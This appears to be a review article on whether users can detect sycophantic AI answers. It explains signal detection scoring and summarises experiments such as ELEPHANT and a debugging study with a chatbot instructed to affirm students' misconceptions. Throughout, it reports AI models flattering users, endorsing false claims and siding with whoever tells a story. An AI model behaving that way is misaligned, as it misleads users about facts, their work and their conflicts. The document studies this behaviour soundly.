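# Can users detect when an assistant is telling them what they want to hear?

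## What is a sycophantic answer, and what counts as detecting one?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs that run on large language models, which learn to produce replies from very large amounts of text. People ask them for facts, comments on their work, and advice about money, health and quarrels at home. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to shift its answer toward what the user believes or wants, beyond what the evidence warrants. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew a model update because its replies had become too agreeable. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) opens with this case.

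Users could discount sycophantic answers if they could reliably tell them from straight answers, which follow the evidence whether or not they please the user. To find out whether users can do this, researchers need a definition of a sycophantic answer and a way to score users' attempts to detect one, both of which are harder to produce than they seem.

### The forms it takes

The best-known form is agreement sycophancy, in which the assistant endorses the user's claim or opinion. For example, a user wrongly insists that 17 times 6 is 112, and the assistant apologises and accepts the figure. Flattery is explicit praise of the user or their work, as when a student pastes in a flat poem and the assistant says it is ready for a magazine. Social sycophancy affirms the user as a person, including their actions, feelings and self-image. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example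 of a user who had been pretending to a girlfriend to be broke and unemployed, and asked whether that was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o replied that it was not, and credited the user with a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

An assistant can also be sycophantic by leaving something out. Suppose a user asks for help wording a resignation letter and mentions in passing that the new job is so far only a verbal promise. If the assistant polishes the letter without bringing up the risk, its reply can be sycophantic even if every sentence in it is true. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophancy from hallucination (the invention of facts) because a sycophantic answer can be accurate and still lean toward pleasing the user. A sycophantic answer can also contradict what the user has just said. In an example from Cheng (2025), a user writes "I think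 I did something wrong" and the assistant replies that they didn't, which is what they hoped to hear.

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours in them by whether the assistant accommodates the user's positions or the user as a person, and by whether it does so explicitly or implicitly.

| | Toward the user's positions | Toward the user as a person |
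|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Confirms a false claim; adopts the user's opinion | Praises work or character beyond its merit; endorses feelings whether or not the situation supports them |
| Implicit | Leaves a flawed premise uncorrected; selects evidence that favours the user's leaning | Lowers its standards; withholds criticism that might hurt |

Of the 70 papers, 44 cover cases in which a model gives up a correct, checkable answer in favour of the user's error, and only one covers implicit deference to the user's competence.

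Specialists disagree about which behaviours are sycophantic. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% of them thought sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, their ratings of the behaviours differed widely. Accommodating the user's positions, whether openly or implicitly, averaged a little over 1. Behaviour directed at the person averaged 1.15 when it was explicit and 0.14, close to neutral, when it was implicit. So if an experiment finds that lay users fail to spot softened criticism, the result may partly reflect how the experiment labelled it, because many experts would not have called it sycophantic either.

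Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that a reply is sycophantic when three conditions all hold. First, the user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves. Second, the reply moves toward that cue. Third, the move compromises accuracy, independent reasoning or needed correction. To test the third condition, they suggest asking whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different. Warmth, sympathy and agreement are therefore not sycophantic in themselves. An assistant that changes its answer because the user has produced new evidence, or that consoles a user without distorting the facts, meets the first two conditions but not the third.

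### Why one reply rarely settles the matter

The third condition is hard for a user to check, because an assistant may agree with the user because the user is right. Suppose a tenant believes that the landlord has no right to keep the deposit, and an assistant confirms it. The reply could be word for word the same whether the assistant relied on the terms of the lease or merely agreed with the tenant regardless of them. The counterfactual test is whether the answer would have been different if the tenant had held the opposite view or told the landlord's side of the story, but the tenant never sees that other answer.

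To identify sycophantic answers, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, first asked a model a neutral question about an everyday choice, such as whether cleaning up after pets is good or bad. They asked it 30 times and kept the topic only if at least 80% of the replies fell on one side, because models vary from one run to the next and a single changed answer could be chance. They then opened a new conversation in which the user stated the opposite preference without arguing for it. They counted the reply as sycophantic if it took the user's side. Across 17 models, the rate of such reversals ranged from 5% to 56%.

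Some of those reversals may be defensible, because in a matter of taste a person's preference is itself a reason, though Jiang and colleagues argue that a bare preference adds no relevant information. The models did reverse more often on education (39%) and relationships (32%) than on health (13%) or the environment (7%). The procedure provides firmer evidence that reversals are hard to detect from a single reply. AI judges without special training, given only the text, did little better than chance at identifying them, although the researchers had made the task harder by forbidding the models to open with a remark on the user's preference.

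Cheng and colleagues adapted the test to personal conflicts by presenting each conflict from both sides. Their benchmark, ELEPHANT, is a fixed set of prompts for comparing models. It draws partly on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which readers had cleared the poster, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the viewpoint of the party at fault. They then asked 11 models for only a verdict on each version. On average, a model cleared both the original poster and the party at fault in 48% of the conflicts.

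In every one of those pairs, the wronged party got the same verdict the forum's readers had given. That person could have studied the answer closely, or shown it to a friend, and found no fault in it. Someone would have to compare the two replies to see that the verdict favoured whoever told the story. Cheng and colleagues note that a user can hardly judge from one query whether a model affirms too much, especially given confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

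The 48% is an average over models from 2025, which ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for the small open model Llama-3-8B. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) repeated the test in May 2026 on 1,000 of the pairs, this time through consumer websites. Gemini 3 Flash cleared both sides in about 21% of conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 38%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 43% and ChatGPT-5.3 in 45%. Through the programming interface that developers use, the rates for Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT were roughly half as high, and DeepSeek's was nearly twice as high, so the same model can behave quite differently depending on how a person reaches it. Telling a model to judge claims on their merits helps only somewhat. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), this instruction lowered GPT-5.4-mini's rate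 from 24.6% to 19.4%.

The retold stories were also flawed. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of them had lost important details. If a retelling omits what put the narrator in the wrong, "not at fault" may be a fair verdict on the story as told. Counting only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate of double-siding by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial.

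Training on human approval is a known source of sycophancy. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of replies and train the model to produce the kind people prefer. In the preference data that Cheng and colleagues examined, the preferred replies validated the user more often than the rejected ones. Of the experts in Ye and colleagues' survey, 88.7% agreed that such training is the primary cause of sycophancy.

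### Four steps from noticing to correcting

"Seeing through" flattery can mean several things, which need not happen together. Suppose a user tells an assistant they plan to leave a salaried job and open a café, and the assistant calls the plan sound.

The user first notices that the assistant agrees with them, which only requires reading the answer. To judge the agreement unwarranted, they have to conclude that a straight answer would have been less favourable. For that, they need to know something about cafés, or about what the assistant tells other people with similar plans. A user who gets this far may then trust the assistant less, and give less weight to what it says next about the lease or the menu. The last step is for the user to correct their own belief, so that their confidence in the café returns to where it was before the praise.

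Detection, in the strict sense, belongs to the judging step and means correctly telling sycophantic answers from straight ones. Influence, which belongs to the last step, is the change an answer causes in a user's beliefs, confidence, intentions or choices. A user can judge correctly and still be influenced, as when they know the assistant's praise for their plan is empty but still think slightly better of the plan. The steps can also happen out of order. Many people distrust every chatbot before reading its reply, so their low trust doesn't show whether they noticed anything in it. Users can overcorrect too, for example by dropping a good plan merely because the assistant liked it.

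This is why we can't conclude from a change of belief in an experiment that people missed the sycophancy, or from their spotting it that they are safe from it.

### Scoring the judgment

To score detection, a researcher needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of sycophantic answers that a person flags as sycophantic. The false-alarm rate is the share of straight answers that the person flags by mistake. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, combines them in two formulas:

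d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0; z(0.60) is about 0.25, z(0.40) about −0.25 and z(0.20) about −0.84. The formulas rest on a model in which each answer arouses some suspicion, sycophantic answers arouse more on average, and the person flags any answer whose suspicion passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average suspicion aroused by the two kinds of answer. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold. Zero means the person leans neither way, a positive value means reluctance to flag, and a negative value means readiness to flag.

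If Ana reads 100 sycophantic and 100 straight answers and flags 60 of the sycophantic ones and 40 of the straight ones, her d′ is 0.253 − (−0.253), or about 0.51, and her c is 0. If Ben reads the same answers and also flags 60 of the sycophantic ones but only 20 of the straight ones, his d′ is 0.253 − (−0.842), or about 1.1, and his c is −½(0.253 − 0.842), or about 0.29. Ben is roughly twice as sensitive as Ana and somewhat less inclined to flag answers. If they had read only the sycophantic answers, their scores would have been equal.

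| User | Sycophantic answers flagged (of 100) | Straight answers flagged (of 100) | d′ | c | All judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 40 | 0.51 | 0 | 60% |
| Ben | 60 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 70% |
| Carla | 90 | 80 | 0.44 | −1.06 | 55% |
| Dev | 100 | 100 | 0 | −2.58 | 50% |

Carla flags 90 of the 100 sycophantic answers, far more than Ben, but she also flags most of the straight ones, so she tells the two kinds apart less well than Ana does. Dev flags every answer, so he misses no sycophantic ones, but this doesn't count as detection because his verdict is the same whatever he reads. He also dismisses every honest answer that confirms he was right.

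Dev's rates need a small adjustment because z(1.00) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used a common correction that adds half a response to the count of flags and one to the number of items. Both of Dev's rates then become 100.5 out of 101, so his d′ is still 0. The study also left "not sure" responses out of the calculation. That choice matters for sycophancy too, because "not sure" is often the most sensible thing to say about a single reply.

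Calibration is the match between how confident a person is in a judgment and how often such judgments are right, which sensitivity does not measure. In the mix of 100 and 100, Ben flags 80 answers, and 60 of those flags are correct, or 75%. If he feels about 75% sure when he flags an answer, his flags are well calibrated. If he feels certain, he is overconfident. His d′ is 1.10 in both cases.

The right level of confidence also depends on how common sycophancy is. If Ben switches to an assistant that gives 100 sycophantic answers in every 1,000, with the same skill and threshold he raises 60 correct flags and 180 false ones. Only a quarter of his flags are now right, so the confidence that suited him before is three times too high. Measured rates differ so much between models, and between two routes to the same model, that few users can know how often their assistant is sycophantic. Their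 confidence still affects whether they bother to ask someone else.

### What the usual measures can show

To calculate d′, researchers need to know which answers are sycophantic and ask users directly about each answer. Studies of sycophancy often use less direct measures, and even the labels on the answers can be unreliable. For example, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an assistant designed to agree with users' views with one designed to stay neutral. The label "sycophantic" fits the first assistant's general behavior, but in a given exchange the user's view may have deserved support, and a participant who saw nothing wrong with the reply would have been right.

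Perceived objectivity, a user's rating of how impartial the assistant seemed, is a fairly close measure of whether the user detected sycophancy. If users rate a sycophantic assistant as highly as one that isn't, they have not told the two apart as a group, though equal averages can hide some users who noticed the slant and others who took agreement as a sign of fairness. A lower rating for the sycophantic assistant is weaker evidence of detection than it seems, because gushing or wordy replies could lower the rating even if users never questioned the substance.

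Trust ratings are an even worse measure of detection. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. On a separate test with repeated pushback, the version instructed to put accuracy first ended with the correct answer 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the model without special instructions. Users trusted the more accurate version less (3.73 against 4.26 on a five-point scale) and found it less respectful. If trust ratings measured detection, users would have trusted that version more. The ratings measured approval, and it is unclear even what users disapproved of, since the instructions may have changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree.

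Rehani and colleagues ask readers about sycophancy directly, using an eight-item scale that covers uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Readers' scores clearly separated chatbots instructed to flatter from those instructed to challenge. However, the readers were judging other people's conversations and had nothing of their own at stake. Some of the items, such as whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, also show only that a reader noticed agreement, not whether the support was deserved.

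Interviews and other first-hand accounts can show what people look for. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) lists several tactics that ChatGPT users described, including watching for flattering words, asking a rival assistant the same question and feeding in deliberately faulty logic. But users can't report the sycophantic answers they mistook for straight ones, and they seldom find out which straight answers they wrongly dismissed. Their accounts therefore can't be used to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

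Users' choices also don't show whether they detected sycophancy. Someone who goes back to a sycophantic assistant may not have noticed the sycophancy, or may have noticed and liked it. A choice tests detection only if researchers show the person two replies, one of them known to be sycophantic, and ask which one it is. Dev's blanket distrust would not help him on this test, because he would have to pick one reply.

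## Do people notice when an assistant is siding with them?

In several experiments, people talked with an assistant that took their side. Most of the experiments measured how this affected people's judgment and how much they liked the assistant. Few included a question about whether people had noticed the assistant siding with them, and those questions differed between experiments.

### Debugging with a chatbot that never disagrees

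*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports the small experiment that addresses this question most directly. The researchers gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to repair, one that predicted whether a person had a high income and one that predicted the quality of a wine. Each contained four conceptual errors that the researchers had planted. The students knew the basics of the subject but were not fluent in it, so they had many wrong ideas about what was broken. The students wrote down their guesses and then had 10 to 15 minutes to work on the program with a chatbot, starting from those guesses.

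Each student repaired one program with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a corrective one. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's likely misconceptions, which a second model drew up from the student's messages. The sycophantic chatbot was instructed to affirm the student's beliefs even when they were flawed, and never to correct them or hint at a better answer. The corrective chatbot had no such instructions and tended to use the list to correct students. For example, if a student thought the wine program was overfitting (memorising its examples instead of learning a general pattern), the sycophantic chatbot would help the student treat overfitting, even though the real fault was closer to the opposite.

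Bo and colleagues scored the repaired programs by F1-score, which is high when a program finds most of the cases it is looking for and raises few false alarms. With the corrective chatbot, students closed on average 49% of the gap between the broken program and a fully repaired one. With the sycophantic chatbot, they closed 5%, which was not distinguishable from no improvement. Students asked misguided questions about equally often with both chatbots and relied on them to a similar degree. But they followed unhelpful advice in 47% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the corrective one.

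After both sessions, the interviewer asked the students to describe any differences between the chatbots. Nobody had told them that there were any. Twelve students said they noticed none. Five mentioned differences unrelated to sycophancy, such as formatting, tone or the depth of the explanations. Seven described sycophancy in their own words. Three of them said one chatbot was more agreeable, two said it reinforced their ideas, and two said it offered no alternatives.

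Of the 24 students, 17 (71%) did not describe sycophancy, but five of those 17 did report a difference of some kind, so only half the students saw no difference. The paper's introduction incorrectly gives 71% as the share of users who detected no difference. The sample is so small that the true share of such students who would notice the sycophancy could plausibly be anywhere between about 15% and 49%.

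The interviews suggest that some students noticed that something had gone wrong but blamed themselves. One thought the session with the sycophantic chatbot had gone badly because their own questions were uninformed. Another said it hadn't offered alternative ideas because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. Even a student who said that the sycophantic chatbot "just validated my ideas" added that the prompting might have been the reason. The ratings also suggest that students noticed some effects of sycophancy without attributing them to the chatbot's agreement. They found the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but they rated the corrective one higher for helping them consider alternatives and believed their program had improved more with it.

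Knowing about sycophancy in general did not help students much in noticing it. Twelve students told the interviewer that their everyday chatbots give inconsistent answers to keep agreeing with them, but only four of them were among the seven who described sycophancy in the experiment. Neither knowledge of machine learning nor frequent chatbot use predicted who noticed, although with 24 people only a very strong relationship would have shown up.

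Noticing did not always protect the students either. One of the seven, who had come to over-rely on the sycophantic chatbot, said afterwards that it "just said my thoughts are right". Another, who had spent many turns trying to get irrelevant code to run, said they simply followed the chatbot when they were lost. Both may have recognised the pattern only in hindsight, once they could compare the two chatbots.

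Bo and colleagues asked an outside expert in machine learning to compare the two chatbots' replies to the same misguided questions, without saying which chatbot had written which. The expert found the sycophantic chatbot more validating 77% of the time and the corrective one 3% of the time. The expert was in a better position to see the difference than the students, who had to notice it while trying to fix a program they only half understood. The expert knew the subject, could compare both replies and was asked directly about validation.

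The figure of 7 in 24 may be too high or too low for ordinary use. The list of misconceptions made the corrective chatbot more corrective than a normal assistant, so the contrast was probably sharper than users meet in daily life. But 15 minutes is a short time to get to know a chatbot, and many students who at first reported no difference named some when the interviewer pressed them. The experiment also provides no false-alarm rate. Every student used one sycophantic and one corrective chatbot, so we don't know how many would have described one of two equally straightforward chatbots as more agreeable.

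### Quarrels, and an assistant that seems "objective"

The students' program at least reported its own performance, but someone who asks an assistant about a quarrel gets no such feedback. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by much of the team behind the ELEPHANT benchmark, reports three experiments on this situation with 2,405 people.

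In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from r/AmITheAsshole. The forum's readers had blamed the poster in each dispute, but GPT-4o had not. In one dispute, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. The brother's wife finds out and spends the rest of the day in tears. Each participant read one reply, which either cleared the poster or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other as unreasonable and unjustified. Both were told to stay polite and empathetic.

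Participants who received sycophantic replies judged themselves more in the right than the other participants did, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in the live chats. They were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. They also thought the replies were better, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again.

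When Cheng and colleagues gave the conversations from the live chats to GPT-4o and GPT-5, both models endorsed the user's actions about as often as the sycophantic chatbot had. Participants may have found nothing odd about the chatbot because it behaved much like assistants they already knew.

The article's best-known figure, that AI models affirm users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a difference in percentage points, though it is easy to misread as a relative increase. On open questions about personal problems, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of cases. A relative increase of 49% would put the models' rate at about 58%. In the preprint, which has the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report rates between 77% and 94% for the 11 models, with an average of about 87%, more than double the human rate. These percentages cover only replies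 that explicitly endorsed or rejected the person's action. More than half of every model's replies did neither, as did 69% of the human ones.

None of this establishes whether participants noticed the sycophancy. The closest measure is perceived objectivity, which the researchers asked about in only one of the three experiments, with 801 people. Among participants who thought the adviser more objective, a sycophantic reply did more to convince them that they were right and to reduce their willingness to make amends. This could be because suspicion protects people, or because people whom the reply had convinced then rated the adviser as objective because they agreed with it.

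The article also says that participants "frequently" described sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify participants' comments that called the assistant objective, neutral or unbiased. These made up 7% of comments on sycophantic assistants and 8% of comments on the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

More than nine in ten participants wrote nothing about objectivity, so the count can't show that users couldn't tell the difference. Cheng and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory because it misses anyone who found the assistant objective without saying so. The live chats also had no even-handed chatbot for comparison. The "non-sycophantic" version was meant to find the user at fault whatever the user had done, so a participant who called it objective was making much the same mistake as one who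 said this of the sycophantic version.

The experiments had no neutral condition either because, the researchers explain, people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Without one, we can't tell how much of the gap in self-righteousness came from sycophantic replies raising it and how much from critical replies lowering it. If people hear support in a reply that takes no side, they may also have trouble distinguishing it from one that openly takes theirs.

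Half of the same 801 people were told that the reply came from another person and half that it came from an AI system, although an AI had written all the replies. Participants rated the replies labelled as AI lower in quality, trusted their source less, especially its integrity, and were less inclined to return to it. Yet a sycophantic reply shifted their view of the quarrel about as much under either label.

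Their distrust applied to AI advice in general, whether or not it was sycophantic, and did not lead them to discount the sycophantic replies. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change in response bias than in sensitivity. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similarly limited result even when the warning was about sycophancy itself.

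### Which chatbots people call biased

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues had people discuss political topics with chatbots that either validated or challenged their views. People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Talking to the validating chatbots also made people more extreme and more certain in their opinions.

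Rathje and colleagues then separated the effects of two things a sycophantic chatbot does, presenting facts that favour one side and validating the user. The one-sided facts made opinions more extreme and more certain, while the validation made the conversation enjoyable. A user who watches only for compliments would therefore miss the source of the influence, because a chatbot could give no praise and still change the user's mind by choosing which facts to mention.

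The bias ratings are stronger evidence that people fail to detect slant than ratings of trust or quality, because they measure perceived slant directly. They suggest that people can notice one-sidedness, but mainly when it goes against them. The comparison is imperfect, since a chatbot that challenges everything a person says may seem biased partly because it is tiresome.

If people judged bias only by whether an answer disagreed with them, they would do worse than chance at detecting sycophancy. Suppose a user, Eli, calls an answer slanted whenever it contradicts him and fair otherwise. Among 100 sycophantic answers, all of which agree with him, he flags none. If half of 100 straight answers contradict him, he flags 50 of those. With the usual correction for a rate of zero, his d′ is about −2.6, which is negative because he flags straight answers more often than sycophantic ones. Few people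 can be as consistent as Eli, but even a mild version of his habit would lead them to mistake honest disagreement for bias.

Most users never use an assistant instructed to flatter them or argue with them. Naveed and Fain's experiment on policy discussions included an unmodified model alongside the accuracy-first version and two sycophantic ones, one mild and one strong. The topics were stricter content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated the unmodified model about the same as both sycophantic versions for respect, satisfaction and trust.

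Many participants may never have pushed the assistant to abandon a correct answer, since they were discussing matters of opinion and averaged between three and four exchanges per topic. They may therefore not have seen the large difference measured in the separate test with repeated pushback, where the strongly sycophantic version ended with the correct answer only 8.7% of the time, against 59.6% for the unmodified model.

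The two versions behaved similarly on other tests. Naveed and Fain checked whether a model gave warmer feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics after the user said they really liked it. The unmodified model did so in 95% of the comparisons that were not ties, and the strongly sycophantic version did so in 90%. Participants who rated the two assistants similarly may therefore have been accurately describing what they saw.

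Off-the-shelf chatbots can be sycophantic themselves, which complicates any experiment that uses one as the non-sycophantic comparison. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) avoids this mistake by comparing a "More Sycophantic" chatbot with a "Baseline" whose instructions aim to reproduce the sycophancy of products like ChatGPT. If people can't tell two such chatbots apart, they have failed to distinguish more sycophancy from less, but they might still recognise a non-sycophantic answer.

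### When sycophancy costs an assistant trust

Not every experiment finds that people reward sycophancy. In *Flattering to Deceive*, a 2024 study that predates most of this research, Carro had people answer factual questions using either standard ChatGPT or a version built to be sycophantic. After the first round, they could choose whether to keep using the assistant. Those with the sycophantic version trusted their assistant less, both by their own reports and in their behavior.

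The type of question probably explains much of the difference between Carro's results and those of the experiments on quarrels. Carro's questions had right answers, and participants could check what the assistant told them, so an assistant that endorsed a wrong answer risked looking incompetent. In a quarrel there is usually nothing to look up. Even so, lower trust doesn't prove that Carro's participants detected sycophancy. They could have lost trust because they saw the assistant make errors, without noticing that those errors followed their own beliefs.

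People don't always lose trust in a chatbot when they can check its results. The students in Bo and colleagues' study found both chatbots equally reliable. One student marked the corrective chatbot down after it correctly diagnosed overfitting in the income program. The student had already ruled out overfitting, ignored the suggested fix and still believed at the end that the chatbot had been wrong.

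How much the assistant validates the user may also matter. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had people rate replies that validated a user's account of a problem to five different degrees. Perceived sycophancy rose with each level, as intended. Trust and perceived competence rose at first and then fell, so people rated the replies in the middle most highly. This pattern could reconcile some of the conflicting results, because an assistant that becomes more validating may gain or lose trust depending on where it starts. People could also notice that one assistant is more sycophantic than another yet trust both equally, if one validates them too little for their taste and the other too much.

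Yu and Rau's participants could evidently tell more validation from less when asked about it in a questionnaire. People who chat with an assistant themselves can also do this, at least when the versions they use differ enough. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* relied partly on participants' perceptions to confirm that its agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots behaved as designed. This is evidence that people notice agreement, but it doesn't show that they can judge when the agreement is unwarranted.

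People may find it harder to judge whether an assistant is siding with them when they have a stake in the conversation. Rehani and colleagues wondered why sycophantic chatbots do well in the real world when people who read others' conversations think poorly of them. They suggest that outsiders may be more sensitive to the signs because the chatbot isn't flattering them. This is plausible, but they support the claim that recipients notice less by citing Bo and colleagues, whose evidence comes from 24 students. Comparing those students with the outside expert doesn't settle the question either, because the expert also knew more and saw both replies at once.

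### Failed detection or favourable ratings?

Most of the evidence that people fail to notice sycophancy shows only that they like it, or at least do not mind it. Cheng and colleagues, Naveed and Fain, and Bo and colleagues had more than 2,600 people read an assistant's replies or talk to an assistant about a problem, a program or a policy. Only Bo and colleagues' 24 students had to say how a sycophantic chatbot differed from another one. Another 801 people rated objectivity. For nearly everyone else, the only data are ratings such as quality, trust, respect and satisfaction.

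Two results are the main evidence that users fail to detect sycophancy. Seventeen of 24 novices did not describe a strong slant that had lost them most of their progress, and people in political conversations called the chatbot that agreed with them unbiased. Because these results come from quite different tasks, they make it likely that many users miss sycophancy when nobody has prompted them to look for it. They don't show how many users would find it if they did look, or how many straight answers those users would mistake for sycophancy.

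A fairly small change to the live-chat experiment would have largely answered this question. At the end, Cheng and colleagues told all 800 participants whether their chatbot had been set to agree or disagree with them. If they had first asked each person to guess, and had given a third group a chatbot that followed the evidence, they could have calculated a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for people discussing their own lives.

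## Which signs do people pick up, and which do they miss?

Users have to infer from indirect cues whether an assistant has shifted its answer toward what they want to hear. These cues include a compliment, a warm tone, a change of position or the lack of an obvious objection. A cue is useful only if users notice it and it occurs more often in sycophantic answers than in straight ones. A compliment in the first line is easy to notice, but many straight answers open with one too. A missing counterargument can be much more revealing, but it is hard to notice because nothing in the answer points to it.

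Praise, warmth and enthusiasm are cues in the assistant's tone. Content cues are what it claims, which facts it picks and what it leaves out. Agreement sycophancy occurs in the content, so tone is at best indirect evidence of it.

### Praise is the sign people name

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, ChatGPT users said they watched for flattering words, typically superlatives and fawning phrases. Some also read the model's closing remarks as an attempt to keep them engaged.

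Praise becomes more common as replies become more sycophantic, but only up to a point. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) used 175 replies arranged in seven steps from least to most sycophantic. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 4 on several traits. Open flattery averaged 0 on the two lowest steps, 1.2 on the middle step and the maximum of 4 on the three highest. Conformity to the user's beliefs rose by only about 0.15 points per step. In these replies, praise distinguished the more sycophantic half of the range from the less sycophantic half, but it didn't distinguish among the three highest steps. Real assistants may combine praise and conformity differently.

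Readers can notice agreement as well as praise, but they apparently don't take agreement as a reason for doubt. In one of Rehani and colleagues' samples, chatbots instructed to flatter and those instructed to challenge differed by 2.17 standard deviations on uncritical agreement, 1.85 on obsequiousness and 0.46 on excitement. The more obsequious a chatbot seemed, the less readers trusted it (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in two samples), and the more excited it seemed, the more they trusted it (0.24 and 0.25). Agreement had almost no relation to trust (−0.01 and 0.02).

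### The same agreement in two tones

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied tone and content separately. They had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. Every chatbot was meant to open with a balanced overview and then ask for the person's opinion. Two then took the person's side; they were instructed to mention only benefits when talking to supporters and only risks when talking to sceptics. The other two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one chatbot used complimentary phrases such as "You're absolutely right!" and the other avoided praise and emotion.

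Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot's authenticity on a seven-point scale, answering questions about whether its replies had felt artificial or insincere and whether it was pretending in order to please. Higher scores mean it seemed more genuine.

| | Kept presenting both sides | Took the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary tone | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |

The complimentary chatbot seemed 0.48 points less authentic when it took the user's side, while the neutral one seemed 0.38 points more authentic. The effect is small. The interaction between tone and stance explained about 2% of the variation in authenticity not explained by other factors (partial η² = 0.02, p = 0.033). This is evidence that the two gaps differ from each other, but with standard errors of about 0.2 points per group, neither gap is clearly distinguishable from chance on its own.

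The effect on trust is even less certain. Sun and Wang estimated how much trust a chatbot gained or lost through how authentic it seemed. By this measure, agreeing with the user earned less trust when the chatbot was complimentary than when it was neutral. The difference was 0.16 points for trust in its competence and 0.12 for willingness to use it again. But compliments also made the chatbot feel more like a social partner (4.10 against 3.56), and agreement made people less irritated and resistant (2.09 against 2.75). Both were associated with greater trust in its competence. A complimentary chatbot that agrees with everything may therefore lose trust for seeming fake and regain some of it for being pleasant.

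Sun and Wang also asked participants whether the chatbot had seemed to adjust its opinions to match theirs. Chatbots that did adjust scored 4.58 out of 7, and those that presented both sides scored 4.01, almost exactly the midpoint. The gap is about a third of a standard deviation. If we treat that as a d′, participants were worse at telling the two kinds of chatbot apart than Ana, the imaginary user with a d′ of 0.51. This may understate their ability, because each person rated only one chatbot and people use rating scales differently.

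The experiment also made the shift easier to see than usual, because the chatbot gave a balanced view before the user spoke. Someone who states an opinion in their first message has no earlier position from the chatbot to compare with its reply.

The University of Florida's public summary, *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), says the shifts became much less noticeable without compliments. This is plausible, but the crossed pattern is in ratings of authenticity. The ratings of how much the chatbot adjusted its opinions compare all the agreeing chatbots with all the balanced ones, regardless of tone, so they don't show whether compliments made the shifts easier to notice.

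Participants' comments suggest how a neutral tone might make people less suspicious. One man whose neutral chatbot took his side noticed that it was agreeing with him, but he thought this was because he "was making good points". Among those with the complimentary version, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". Ten participants complained that an overly agreeable chatbot added little of substance. But not everyone who was praised became suspicious. A 69-year-old man said his complimentary chatbot made valid points that "pleasantly countered" his own, although it had been instructed to argue only his side. He may have been thinking of its opening overview.

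The neutral chatbots were also more formal, so formality may account for part of the difference. Participants rated the two tones almost equally complimentary (4.97 versus 4.81), which is surprising given how different the instructions were.

### Ranking graded replies

The five levels of reply in Yu and Rau's study were critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. About 500 people rated replies to personal conflicts, and another 500 rated replies to workplace conflicts. The six questions on their Perceived AI Sycophancy Scale include whether the praise felt exaggerated, whether the assistant was siding with the user just to please them, and whether it would have agreed even if the user had clearly been in the wrong. The last of these is close to the counterfactual test.

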